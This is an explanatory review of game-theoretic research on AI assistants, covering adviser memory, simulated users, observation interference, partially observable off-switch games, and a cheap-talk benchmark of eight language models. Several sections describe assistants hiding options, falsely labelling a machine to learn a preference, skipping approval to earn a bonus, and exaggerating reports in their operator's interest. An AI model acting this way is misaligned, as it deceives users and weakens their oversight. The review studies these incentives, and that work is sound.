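The subscript 0 marks the starting beliefs. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, where a belief of 0.5 is 1 to 1 and a belief of 0.8 is 4 to 1. If the conversation multiplies her odds by four, it also multiplies the adviser's odds by four if the adviser has full memory, and by two if κ = 0.5. If the adviser has no memory, its odds don't change.

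When the adviser and the investor start from the same belief, more memory always helps her. Suppose both start at 0.5 and she ends at 0.8. An adviser with full memory also ends at 0.8, and she loses nothing. With half the memory it ends at two thirds and her loss is 0.03, and with no memory it stays at 0.5 and her loss is 0.18.

Now suppose her belief starts at 0.8 and the adviser's at 0.5, and the conversation lowers hers to 0.5. An adviser with no memory is still at 0.5, so it happens to agree with her. An adviser with full memory divides its odds by four, as she did, and ends at 0.2, for a cost of 0.13. It overshoots because it applies the same evidence to a different starting point. If the conversation had instead raised her belief from 0.8 to 0.94, full memory would have reduced the cost from 0.39 to 0.03. So memory can increase the cost when the evidence moves her towards the adviser's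 starting belief.

The model evaluates a recommendation using the investor's final belief, so "hurt" here means worse off according to that belief. If the adviser's starting belief was better founded, then 0.2 is the more accurate estimate of her type and she is mistaken.

Good prompts can make up for an adviser's poor memory. If the investor and the adviser both start at even odds, and clear evidence brings the investor's odds to a million to one, an adviser that absorbs only half of that evidence still reaches a thousand to one. That is close enough to certainty to make its advice nearly perfect.

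Memory in real assistants can also cause a problem that the model leaves out. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants that had stored a note saying the user likes short answers. With the note, between 3 and 38 per cent of answers, depending on the model, made a value-laden choice for the user instead of leaving it to her, compared with at most 3 per cent with neutral memories. The user could not see why the assistant had chosen for her. Huang and Ouyang's investor can correct for the adviser's belief because she knows what it is, but a user who has forgotten about a stored note lacks that knowledge.

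### GPT-5 as both adviser and investor

Huang and Ouyang tested the model in a simulation with GPT-5 playing both the adviser and the investor. They took 500 investor profiles from the 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, an American household survey, and used an 11-item questionnaire from the fund manager Vanguard to determine each investor's true preference and the right portfolio. The simulated investor started with a preset belief and answered the adviser's questions until she reached a threshold or was randomly interrupted. She then saw a recommendation and chose a portfolio.

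Accuracy was 71.3 per cent before the dialogue, 85.4 per cent after it and 87.0 per cent after the recommendation. The dialogue added 14.1 points and the recommendation only 1.6, which fits the model's prediction that most of the benefit comes from investors learning their own preferences. Each extra round of questions added about one point. Random interruptions lowered accuracy by about one point, even after Huang and Ouyang controlled for other factors.

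They also varied what the adviser could see. Accuracy was 83.5 per cent when the adviser saw only the latest question and answer, 88.3 per cent when it saw the whole conversation, and 89.8 per cent when it saw the completed questionnaire. The conversation gave the adviser most of what it could have learned from the questionnaire. Seeing the whole conversation helped on average, but this doesn't rule out overshooting, which would harm only some investors. Huang and Ouyang report that the simulation also supported their result about opinionated advisers.

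The 14.1 points may not measure anything like a person discovering what she wants. The questionnaire fixed a right answer for each simulated investor, and the dialogue helped GPT-5 get closer to it. A real person may have no settled preference to find. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features. Each of them needed examples or an explanation before they could answer about at least one feature. Examples then led to a stated preference in 85 per cent of cases and explanations in 75 per cent. In those cases, a question alone would have produced little evidence, however clearly the person wrote. The examples an assistant picks may also shape the preference it then records.

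Using one model for both adviser and investor probably also makes the conversation too easy, since the two are likely to understand words like "moderate risk" in the same way. Results can depend heavily on the model that plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept a customer-service agent the same and changed only the simulated customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67 to 76 per cent. Success rates with simulated customers also differed from those with American participants by 15 points on average. Simulated customers made the hardest tasks look harder and moderately difficult ones look easier. Simulated users also write more than people do, which gives an adviser more to learn from. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that 15.3 per cent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 per cent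 of GPT-4o's.

A simulated investor also never gets bored. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a language model each conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. For customers who eventually paid, the model's messages showed about the same level of interest as the real ones. For those who did not, 25.1 per cent of the real messages showed resistance but only 13.5 per cent of the simulated ones did. Telling the model that it could lose interest barely narrowed the gap between the two groups. Huang and Ouyang's interruptions happen at random, whereas real investors may leave because the adviser has misunderstood them, in which case the loss from impatience could be much larger than one point.

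The model's adviser is also simpler than a real one might be, because it always recommends its own blend of the targets and never considers how the investor will respond. In the running example, an adviser at 0.5 that thinks she should hold 50 per cent in stocks says "50", and she adds 15 points. A strategic adviser would foresee this and say "35". If she expected that, she would add 30 points, and the adviser would go lower still. A sincere difference of opinion would then give the adviser the same reason to distort its reports as a commission would.

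## Assistants that share the user's goals and still withhold information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant that shares the user's payoff and starting beliefs must sometimes hide information from her, even if she is perfectly rational.

A partially observable assistance game is an assistance game in which the user and the assistant each see only part of the state. For example, an assistant that searches the web sees the pages, while the user sees only its summary. The user may know things about her own computer that the assistant cannot check. The assistant's actions can also change what she sees.

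### What counts as interference

Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate payoff, but would give the user a more informative signal. A signal y is less informative than a signal x if someone who saw only x could produce y by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the state, and nobody could do the reverse. In symbols, there is a rule F such that, for every state s,

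Q(y | s) = Σ F(y | x) × P(x | s)

The sum runs over all values of x. P and Q are the probabilities of the two signals, and F(y | x) is the probability of turning x into y. A bank statement with some lines blacked out is less informative than the full statement, because anyone with the full statement could black out the same lines.

An assistant that knows nothing the user doesn't know never needs to interfere with what she sees. In one example, the assistant tries to install software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she skips it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and her expected payoff is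 0.5. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on users' approval can reward hiding them.

The general proof relies on the fact that a user with the richer signal can ignore the extra information and do whatever she would have done with the poorer one. To do this, she has to know when the assistant would have interfered, and she does know if the assistant sees nothing that she doesn't.

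### Hiding options when the assistant cannot speak

The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a user wants to install CUDA, the software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and asks her computer to list which of the ten versions are available. She can see which are available, and the assistant can see which are compatible with her other software. Both score 1 if she installs a version that is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. The assistant cannot send her a message, but it can delete versions from the list before she sees it.

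The assistant's best policy is to delete every incompatible version from the list. If three versions are available and only one is compatible, the user picks the right one a third of the time from the full list and every time from the filtered list. The assistant can't choose for her because it doesn't know which versions are available. Emmons and colleagues prove that every optimal pair of strategies in this game includes such deletions.

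The user doesn't have to know about the filter, because any version she installs from the list will work. But if she assumes the list is complete, she will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable. That belief doesn't harm her in this game, but it could if she later needed one of those versions for another machine.

In decision theory, a person who decides alone never does worse on average with more information. Emmons and colleagues reconcile the example with this result by distinguishing single actions from whole policies. Deleting one version from the full list takes no knowledge of compatibility, so the deletion on its own makes the list less informative. But a policy of deleting exactly the incompatible versions requires knowing which ones they are, so the filtered list contains information that the full list lacks. A user who knows the policy can conclude that every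 version she sees is compatible, and that every missing version is either incompatible or unavailable.

Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. If a policy did interfere, the assistant could switch to a more informative one and the user could ignore the extra information, so their payoff would not fall. The proof selects the optimal policy that leaves the user least uncertain about the state.

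An assistant can also interfere by doing nothing. If it knows a door is locked, it can show the user by trying the handle in front of her. Not trying the handle counts as interference at the level of the policy, because trying it would have told her more and changed nothing else.

A user who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs accurate even when the assistant interferes with what she observes. She is less certain than she could have been, but things she considers 70 per cent likely still happen 70 per cent of the time. This is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception. If she doesn't know the policy, she can still assign probabilities to the possible policies, but her beliefs will then be only as accurate as those probabilities.

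Suppose only one of two health plans covers a user's surgeon, and the assistant shows her just one plan. An aligned assistant shows the plan that covers the surgeon. An assistant that earns commission shows the plan that pays it more, which covers the surgeon half the time. If she thinks both kinds of assistant are equally likely, she will think there is a 0.75 probability that the plan she sees covers her surgeon. If nearly all such assistants earn commission, the true probability is close to 0.5.

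### Hiding information to learn a preference

An assistant may also withhold information from a user to learn what she prefers. In another example, a user chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. Some machines have graphics chips, and others have only ordinary processors, made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics chips and a little about the brand of processor, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant must choose a machine for her. Getting what she prefers is worth 1 in the first choice and 10 in the second.

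Suppose both machines in the first choice have ordinary processors, and each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way. If the assistant describes the machines truthfully, she picks her favourite brand and scores 1. Her choice reveals nothing about graphics chips, so the assistant has to guess in the later choice, which scores 5 on average, for a total of 6. If the assistant falsely labels one of the machines as having graphics chips, her choice reveals her stronger preference. She then gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is always right, for an average total of 10.5.

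This time the user loses information even if she knows the policy, because she can't tell two ordinary machines from a mixed pair. Emmons and colleagues therefore count the false label as interference at both levels. The assistant uses the label to learn about her preferences without her realizing it.

The assistant needs this trick only because the user picks whatever is best for her at the moment. She could instead use her first choice as a code, taking the machine on the left if she prefers graphics chips and the one on the right if not. That would also yield 10.5 without any false label. But the two would have to agree on the code in advance, and she would have to ignore which machine she wanted, which Emmons and colleagues consider implausible.

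The assistant could also describe the machines truthfully and ask her about graphics chips. The total would then be 11, minus a penalty for the effort of answering. The false label is therefore better only if that penalty is more than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues agree that asking makes sense for a single decision, but they have in mind an assistant that makes many decisions and would tire her with questions.

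They also prove that free communication can remove the need for both kinds of interference. If the user and assistant can send each other free messages that are rich enough to convey everything they privately know, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant never interferes, and the user takes what she sees at face value and picks what is best for her. Communication has to go both ways, because sending messages lets the assistant tell her which versions of CUDA are compatible but doesn't help it learn whether she wants graphics chips.

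Emmons and colleagues doubt that real channels are this good. Communicating takes the user time and effort, and she and the assistant will sometimes misunderstand each other. The British trial of medical chatbots, in which both sides could write whatever they liked, supports them on this point.

### A summary instead of the manual

An assistant may have a reason to hide information from a user who makes mistakes, even if the communication channel between them is perfect. Suppose the user has to choose between two options for a computer command. The worse option is worth 0. The better one is worth 7 half the time and 1 the other half. The assistant can show her the manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which option is better.

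Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses by the Boltzmann rule, a common model of human error:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all options

Here β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her errors disappear. At any β in between, she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value. After reading the summary, she treats the better option as worth 4, the average of 7 and 1. With β = 1, the results are:

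| What she reads | Chance she picks the better option | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual, better option worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, better option worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, average | 86.5% | 3.86 |

The user does worse with the manual than with the summary because she learns from the manual when the choice hardly matters, and the rule makes her careless in those cases. With the summary, she treats every choice as moderately important. Emmons and colleagues attribute the result to the manual being more complicated and so easier to misread, but length plays no part in the formula.

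The summary's advantage is small, and it reverses for a user who makes more mistakes. At β = 0.1, expected utility is 2.60 with the manual and 2.39 with the summary, because the user takes care over a choice only when she knows it is important. An assistant that shortens its answers to protect people from mistakes therefore has to know how they make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to later work.

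### Choosing among five products

Researchers have simulated the trade-off between what an assistant conveys by hiding options and what the user loses. In their game, each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and the product's worth is their sum. The user sees the first quality of every product, and the assistant sees the second quality of some of them. The assistant can hide products but cannot describe them. The user then chooses among the remaining products by the Boltzmann rule, using only the quality she can see. For any given number of products to hide, the assistant does best to hide those with the lowest second quality, counting any quality it can't see as 0.5.

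Emmons and colleagues averaged the payoff over 30,000 runs of each version. When the assistant had seen nothing, every product it hid lowered the payoff. The more it had seen, the more products it should hide to maximize the payoff. When the user chose almost at random, an assistant that had seen two products got the highest payoff by hiding four of the five, which in effect made the choice for her. With a more reliable user, hiding that many products made too little use of what she knew.

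When a user always picks the best product she can see and the assistant sees the second quality of all five, payoffs average 1.33 if the assistant hides nothing, 1.42 if it hides two or three products, and 1.33 again if it hides four. If it could tell her everything it knew, they would average 1.48. Hiding products therefore achieves a little over half the gain of a full message, so in this game there is a stronger case for letting the assistant tell her more than for improving how it chooses which products to hide.

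### Acting without asking

An assistant can also make a decision without consulting the user. Hadfield-Menell and others studied this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which an assistant can carry out an action, drop it, or wait for the user to approve it or switch the assistant off. If the user is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, an assistant with the same payoff as hers loses nothing by always waiting. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study the case where each side knows something the other does not.

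In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code for the job, which may be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the code doesn't run, both score 0. If it does, both score as follows:

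| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code but can't say what kind of code it is, so the user learns nothing from the question. With version 1.0, she expects (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 and refuses. With version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5) ÷ 2 = 2 and agrees. Over the four combinations, they average (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

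They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from a question that the code is modern, so she refuses with version 1.0 and agrees with version 2.0. Their average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant sometimes runs legacy code on the wrong system, but that harm is small and is outweighed by the benefit of informative questions.

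If the assistant can also send the message "legacy" or "modern", it can go back to always asking. The user then agrees only when the code suits her system, and they average (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant with enough messages to report everything it has seen can always leave the decision to the user without loss. If instead the user can report everything she has seen, the assistant can decide alone without loss. In both cases, one of them knows everything the other knows and can safely make the decision.

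Between these extremes, a user with better information can end up making fewer of the decisions. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user knows only whether hers is a version 1 or a version 2, and the best assistant always asks her. If she can also tell version 1.0 from version 1.1, the best assistant runs one of its two kinds of code without asking, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

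### How more messages can mean fewer questions

In the file-deletion game, adding a message made the assistant ask more often. Garber and colleagues show that in other games it can make the assistant ask less. In a simplified version of their example, the assistant has one of three scripts, X, Y or Z, and the user has one of four machines. The assistant knows only its script, the user knows only their machine, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The next table gives the payoff if the script runs. The value for script Z on machine 3 is 1.5 instead of the original 1, because with 1 an assistant that had two messages could still always ask without lowering its expected payoff.

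| | Script X | Script Y | Script Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Machine 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Machine 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Machine 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can ask permission to run its script but can't say which script it has, it should always ask. The user agrees only on machine 4, since on any other machine the likely losses outweigh the gains. Each script contributes 10 to the total, so the average payoff is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. If the assistant ran script Z without asking, Z would contribute only −1 − 1 + 1.5 + 10 = 9.5.

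Now suppose the assistant can send one of two messages with its question. It does best to use one for X and the other for Y. The user then agrees to X on machines 1 and 4 and to Y on machines 2 and 4, so each contributes 15. The assistant would have to reuse a message to also ask about Z, say the one for X. The user would then agree on machine 1, because 5 − 1 is positive, and Z would contribute −1 + 10 = 9. Running Z without asking contributes 9.5, so the assistant stops asking about Z. The average payoff is then 3.29, compared with 3.25 if it always asked. With a third message, it could ask about every script again, for an average of 3.46.

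Asking about Z became less attractive because the user became less cautious when answering questions. When questions were vague, she was cautious, so using them to ask about Z did no harm. Once a message meant "probably X", she agreed more readily, so any other script that shared the message ran on machines where it shouldn't. If script Z is more common and the payoffs are scaled to match, the assistant may almost never ask. Garber and colleagues also give a game in which the assistant asks less when the user has fewer messages to send.

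Extra messages never lower the best average payoff, so a user who cares only about that payoff has no reason to object to them. Garber and colleagues worry that the payoff in such a model may leave out part of what the user wants. If so, an assistant that plays optimally may skip a question and do something she would have stopped.

### If the user does not understand why the assistant is asking

The assistant's questions helped the file-deleting user because she knew when it would ask. Garber and colleagues also consider a user who learns nothing from being asked. Suppose some code is worth 1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3. In situation 2, it is worth 2 if it is type A and −3 if type B. All combinations of situation and type are equally likely, and only the assistant knows the type. A user who can recognise situation 3, but can't tell situations 1 and 2 apart, expects the code to be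 worth 1/4 in those two and agrees to run it. The assistant therefore asks only about type A and doesn't run type B, which gives them both an average of 1/2.

If she can tell all three situations apart, she refuses in situation 2, because 2 and −3 average less than zero, and their average payoff falls to 1/3. The assistant would therefore prefer that she couldn't tell situations 1 and 2 apart, which gives it another reason to interfere with what she sees. If she understood that the assistant asks only about type A, she would agree in situation 2 and their average payoff would still be 1/2.

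A user who misses the meaning of a question can do more harm when asking carries a high penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot can detect whether the shelf's bracket is sound, but the operator can't. To an operator who minds dropped stock, the move is worth 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks the bracket is faulty with probability 0.3, and asking her carries a penalty of 100.

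Before she hears from the robot, she expects the move to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she is inclined to allow it. If she treats a question as routine, she will say yes. The robot foresees this and doesn't ask, because asking would lose 100 and change nothing. When the bracket is faulty, the robot makes the move anyway and the load will probably fall, although both of them would have preferred to stop. But if she understands that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, she stops the move when it asks, and the loss is 100 instead of 840. Even if the robot isn't sure that she minds dropped stock, it should ask as long as the probability that she does is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 0.12.

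Tong finds that the misunderstanding can clear up over time. With a faulty bracket, nine in ten moves end in an accident that never happens with a sound bracket, so the operator soon learns that something is wrong. The robot can also teach her that its questions are warnings by asking even when it expects her to say yes. This means accepting a loss in the current round, which is worthwhile if the robot gives enough weight to future rounds.

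Optimal strategies may also be hard to reach. Garber and colleagues prove that finding the best pair of strategies is NP-hard even in their one-round game, so no known fast method works in general. The user and assistant might instead learn good strategies by playing repeatedly, but the algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues require a user far more methodical than most people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points to a related difficulty with optimal play, in which the user chooses her actions partly to teach the assistant and the assistant interprets them as lessons. Some researchers doubt that assistants should rely on this, because an assistant that looks for lessons may misread a user who isn't trying to teach it.

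### If the payoffs are not quite the same

The results also assume that only the user hears the assistant's advice. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) adds an opponent who hears it too. In one example, the user and a rival each choose one of two places to look for treasure, and split it if they choose the same one. Telling only the user where it is raises her expected share from 1/2 to 3/4, but if the rival hears too, her expected share is still 1/2. In some other games, revealing only part of what the assistant knows can help the user where full disclosure would not.

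*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) deliberately drops the assumption that the assistant and the user share a payoff. The assistant instead scores points for waiting for approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful, in that order of priority. Nayebi sets the weights so that extra usefulness never makes up for acting without approval or lying. He proves that this assistant always waits when it can, however the information is divided between it and the user.

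In the file-deletion game, always asking gives the user the maximum payoff of 2 if the assistant can describe the code. If it can't, she gets 1 instead of 7/4. Because the assistant asks about everything, she can't infer danger from being asked, so it has to put any danger into words. Its truthfulness score requires only that each statement be true, which alone doesn't prevent it from misleading her by choosing which truths to tell. Nayebi's proof that the user benefits on average also requires her to refuse whenever she expects harm, given everything she has seen and heard.

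Payoffs can also differ because someone rewards the assistant for completing tasks. Suppose the file-deleting assistant can say "legacy" or "modern", but earns a bonus b, on top of the shared payoff, whenever the code runs. With legacy code, the user agrees half the time when asked, so the assistant's expected payoff is (3 + b) ÷ 2 if it asks and (3 − 1) ÷ 2 + b if it runs the code at once. It therefore stops asking about legacy code when b is above 1. With modern code, its expected payoff is (5 + b) ÷ 2 if it asks and b if it runs the code at once, so it keeps asking until b is above 5.

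With any bonus between 1 and 5, this assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks about modern code. An assistant with no bonus and no way to describe the code does the same. The user gets 7/4 on average in both cases, and she can't tell from the assistant's behavior whether it is unable to describe the code or is acting to get the bonus.

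## A biased adviser, and eight language models put in its place

A bonus can change what an assistant says as well as when it asks. Suppose a user wants to know what share of her savings to put into stocks. The right share for her, ω, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the assistant knows it. She then chooses a share, a. The assistant's operator earns fees on stock funds, so the assistant wants her to hold b more than is right for her. Their payoffs are:

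User: −(a − ω)²

A: −(a − ω − b)²

If the right share in stocks is 0.40 and b is 0.12, the assistant prefers that she hold 0.52. Unlike the commissioned assistant, which preferred to sell Gold in every state, it doesn't prefer that she put everything into stocks. Because its preferences partly match hers, she can learn something from its messages.

She can't learn the exact number from the assistant, though, because it would distort the number further each time she corrected for the distortion, as a strategic financial adviser would. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that, in every equilibrium, an adviser like this in effect divides the range of states into intervals and reports only which one the state is in.

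### Why the intervals grow

Call the boundaries between intervals t₁, t₂ and so on. When the user hears which interval the state is in, her best choice is its midpoint. Let aⱼ be the midpoint of the interval just below the boundary tⱼ, and aⱼ₊₁ the midpoint of the one just above. If the state is exactly tⱼ, the assistant must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would misreport states close to the boundary. Its ideal action must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

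tⱼ + b = (aⱼ + aⱼ₊₁) ÷ 2

Writing each midpoint in terms of the boundaries and rearranging gives:

tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ = (tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The assistant always has an incentive to round up, and it refrains only because her response to the higher message would overshoot even the action the assistant prefers. High reports have to be vaguer than low ones, which can be fairly precise because they go against the assistant's interest.

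If there are N intervals and the first has length ℓ, their lengths sum to 1, so Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible N is (√(1 + 2/b) − 1) ÷ 2, rounded up to a whole number. Two intervals require 4b < 1, so when b is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling.

With b = 0.12, two intervals are possible (0.48 is less than 1) but three are not (1.44 is more than 1). The first has length (1 − 0.48) ÷ 2 = 0.26, so the assistant says "low" below 0.26 and "high" above it, and the user chooses 0.13 or 0.63. At the boundary, the assistant's preferred share is 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both choices. If the right share is 0.20, its preferred share is 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so it says "low". A more natural split at 0.5 would fail because the user would choose 0.25 or 0.75, and an assistant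 that knew the right share was 0.45 would prefer 0.57, which is closer to 0.75, and say "high".

In this equilibrium the user's average loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³) ÷ 12, or about 0.0352, a typical error of 19 percentage points. Without advice, the loss would be 0.0833 and the typical error 29 points. The assistant's loss is 0.0496, which is the user's loss plus b². If the assistant could commit to telling the exact truth, its loss would be only 0.0144 and the user's would be zero, so both are worse off because it can exaggerate. Economists disagree about whether an operator can make such a commitment credible.

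Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, down to babbling. Economists usually compare behaviour with the most informative equilibrium, which both parties would choose before either knew the state.

### Which disagreements leave room for advice

Crawford and Sobel's assistant always wants more than the user does, and by the same amount. In many sales, the disagreement is less regular. *When Can Communication Be Informative?* (Kamada and Siththaranjan, 2025) describes a shop that sells an old product and a new one. The buyer's preference between them depends on how well the new product suits him, while the seller's depends on what it costs to supply.

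They find that, with only two actions, communication can be informative only if there is at least one state in which both parties prefer the first action and at least one in which both prefer the second. The commissioned assistant never prefers Bronze, so no change to the size of its commission or to the user's prior could make its advice useful. If the parties agree in every state, an informative equilibrium always exists. If they meet the condition but disagree in some states, whether one exists depends on how much is at stake in those states.

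For example, suppose Gold is equally likely to save a user $1,000, cost her $200 more or cost her $1,000 more. Her assistant's payoff is the amount she gains, plus $300 if she buys Gold. Its payoff is therefore higher if she buys Gold in the first two cases and Bronze in the third. If it always recommends the option with the higher payoff, she gains (1,000 − 200) ÷ 2 = $400 on average by following a recommendation of Gold, so she follows it. Over all three cases she gains about $267 on average, compared with $333 if she knew which case she was in and nothing if she always bought Bronze.

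The assistant gets the action it prefers in every case here, and Kamada and Siththaranjan prove that this is typical. If a game with two actions has any informative equilibrium, it has one in which the receiver always takes the sender's favourite action, which amounts to letting the sender choose.

The condition no longer works with three or more actions. Kamada and Siththaranjan give examples in which the parties' preferences are perfectly opposed and messages still carry information, sometimes because the sender chooses its message partly at random. This can help the receiver only when there are more than two states. A general test is probably impractical, because Babichenko and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than babbling does. The sender's best equilibrium, however, is easy to compute when there are only two actions or a small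 fixed number of states.

### Eight models as the adviser

In 2026, researchers turned Crawford and Sobel's game into a benchmark for language models. They gave each of eight models the state, the bias and both payoff formulas, and told it to send the receiver one short message. Four answer directly: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B. The other four are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3.

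The researchers tested each model on the same 200 states at five levels of bias: 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. They also used three wordings of the prompt: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, and one with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important. Including the follow-up experiments, they made 39,569 calls to the models.

The experiment had no receiver, so the researchers estimated how much a reader who knew a model's habits could infer from its messages. Their measure, normalized mutual information, is 0 if the messages carry no information about the state and 1 if they identify which of 20 equal bins it falls in. In the most informative equilibrium, it would fall from 0.53 at the smallest positive bias to 0.18 at the largest. For the eight models together, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.82. The models became less informative as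 the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times the theoretical maximum.

They also didn't divide the states into intervals. They typically reported a number close to the state plus the bias, such as about 0.52 for a state of 0.40 and a bias of 0.12. A straight line fitted to the first four models' reports had a slope between 0.90 and 1.00, with intercepts of 0.007, 0.035, 0.077 and 0.130 at the four positive biases. Telling these models to maximise their payoff rather than to be honest changed the informativeness of their messages by at most a few per cent of the scale.

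Some models may not have understood the game. The researchers asked the first four to state the best action for each party in 15 test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got all 15 right, GPT-4o 13, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 10 and Llama only one. Excluding Llama hardly changes the results for this group.

### Two errors in the measurements

One of the researchers' methods for reading the messages nearly led them to the opposite conclusion. It used sentence embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Embeddings handle words well but lose the value of a numeral such as "0.0592", and almost all the messages were numerals. This method gave the first four models' messages an average informativeness of 0.30, close to the equilibrium average of 0.32, so the error would have looked like strong evidence for the theory.

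A check at zero bias exposed the problem. A model with no bias has no reason to misreport, so its messages should reveal the state almost perfectly, but the embedding method recovered only about half of the variation in the state. The researchers switched to a method that extracts the number when a message contains one and uses embeddings only for other messages, which recovered 99 per cent of the variation.

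They found a second error in how they counted intervals. Their planned formula penalised each extra interval so heavily that the count could never exceed two. It would have counted two intervals for a simulated sender that used exactly the seven in the equilibrium. The corrected formula's count is within one of the right number.

### Told how many intervals to use

To test whether the models were unable to be vague or just not inclined to be, the researchers told them how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but nothing else about it. The reasoning models then named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash did best, with at least 84 per cent at every bias, and Kimi K3 was lowest overall. The models that answer directly almost never did so.

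The researchers conclude that the reasoning models have the ability but don't use it unless asked. That seems right for calculating the boundaries, but the hint also supplies the main idea, which is to answer with an interval at all. In a control experiment, the researchers overstated the number of intervals by two, so that no equilibrium with that many intervals existed. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 then named an interval from the true equilibrium in at most 2 per cent of messages, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9 to 35 per cent. The models mostly didn't return to the correct answer, so the hint probably worked more as an instruction than as a reminder.

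Following the hint wasn't in the models' interest either. At a bias of 0.01, a sender loses 0.0001 if the receiver learns the exact state and 0.0034 in the most informative equilibrium. When the reasoning models took the hint, their loss rose from roughly the first figure to the second. Their usual openness therefore doesn't show that they were giving up payoff to be honest.

### Believing an inflated number

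A predictable exaggeration can be better for a user than an honest but vague answer. The table compares a user's loss in the most informative equilibrium with the loss of a naive user who hears exactly "state plus bias" and believes it.

| Bias | Intervals in equilibrium | Loss in equilibrium | Loss of a naive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 |
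| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |

At a bias of 0.12, the naive user puts 12 points too much into stocks every time, while the rational user in equilibrium has a typical error of 19 points. The naive user does better whenever the equilibrium has at least two intervals, because the rational user's loss with N intervals is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, which is then always more than the naive user's loss of b². The naive user would do better to ignore the assistant only when the bias is above about 0.3.

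The models' messages were messier than this. For the first four models at a bias of 0.12, correcting for each model's habits still left a loss of 0.0103, so a naive user would probably lose more than 0.0144.

A user who knows the bias can subtract it and do better still. But if she subtracts 0.12 from a truthful assistant's report, she loses the same 0.0144 as the naive user, this time by holding too little in stocks instead of too much. To correct a report, she has to know who pays the assistant and roughly how much that affects what it reports.

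A model can also score high on informativeness while lying. If an assistant reports the state plus its bias, the report is false, and a user who believes it does exactly what the assistant wants. The benchmark's measure doesn't penalize this, because a reader who knows the pattern can subtract the bias and recover the state.

### Whether a stated payoff is an incentive

The models in the benchmark didn't actually gain or lose anything from their payoffs. They only read a payoff formula and wrote a message, so some readers will object that this tests role-play rather than a response to incentives.

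The amount the models added closely followed the bias, so the formula affected what they said and worked as a payoff set by instructions. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable test for assistants that get their operator's aims through a system prompt.

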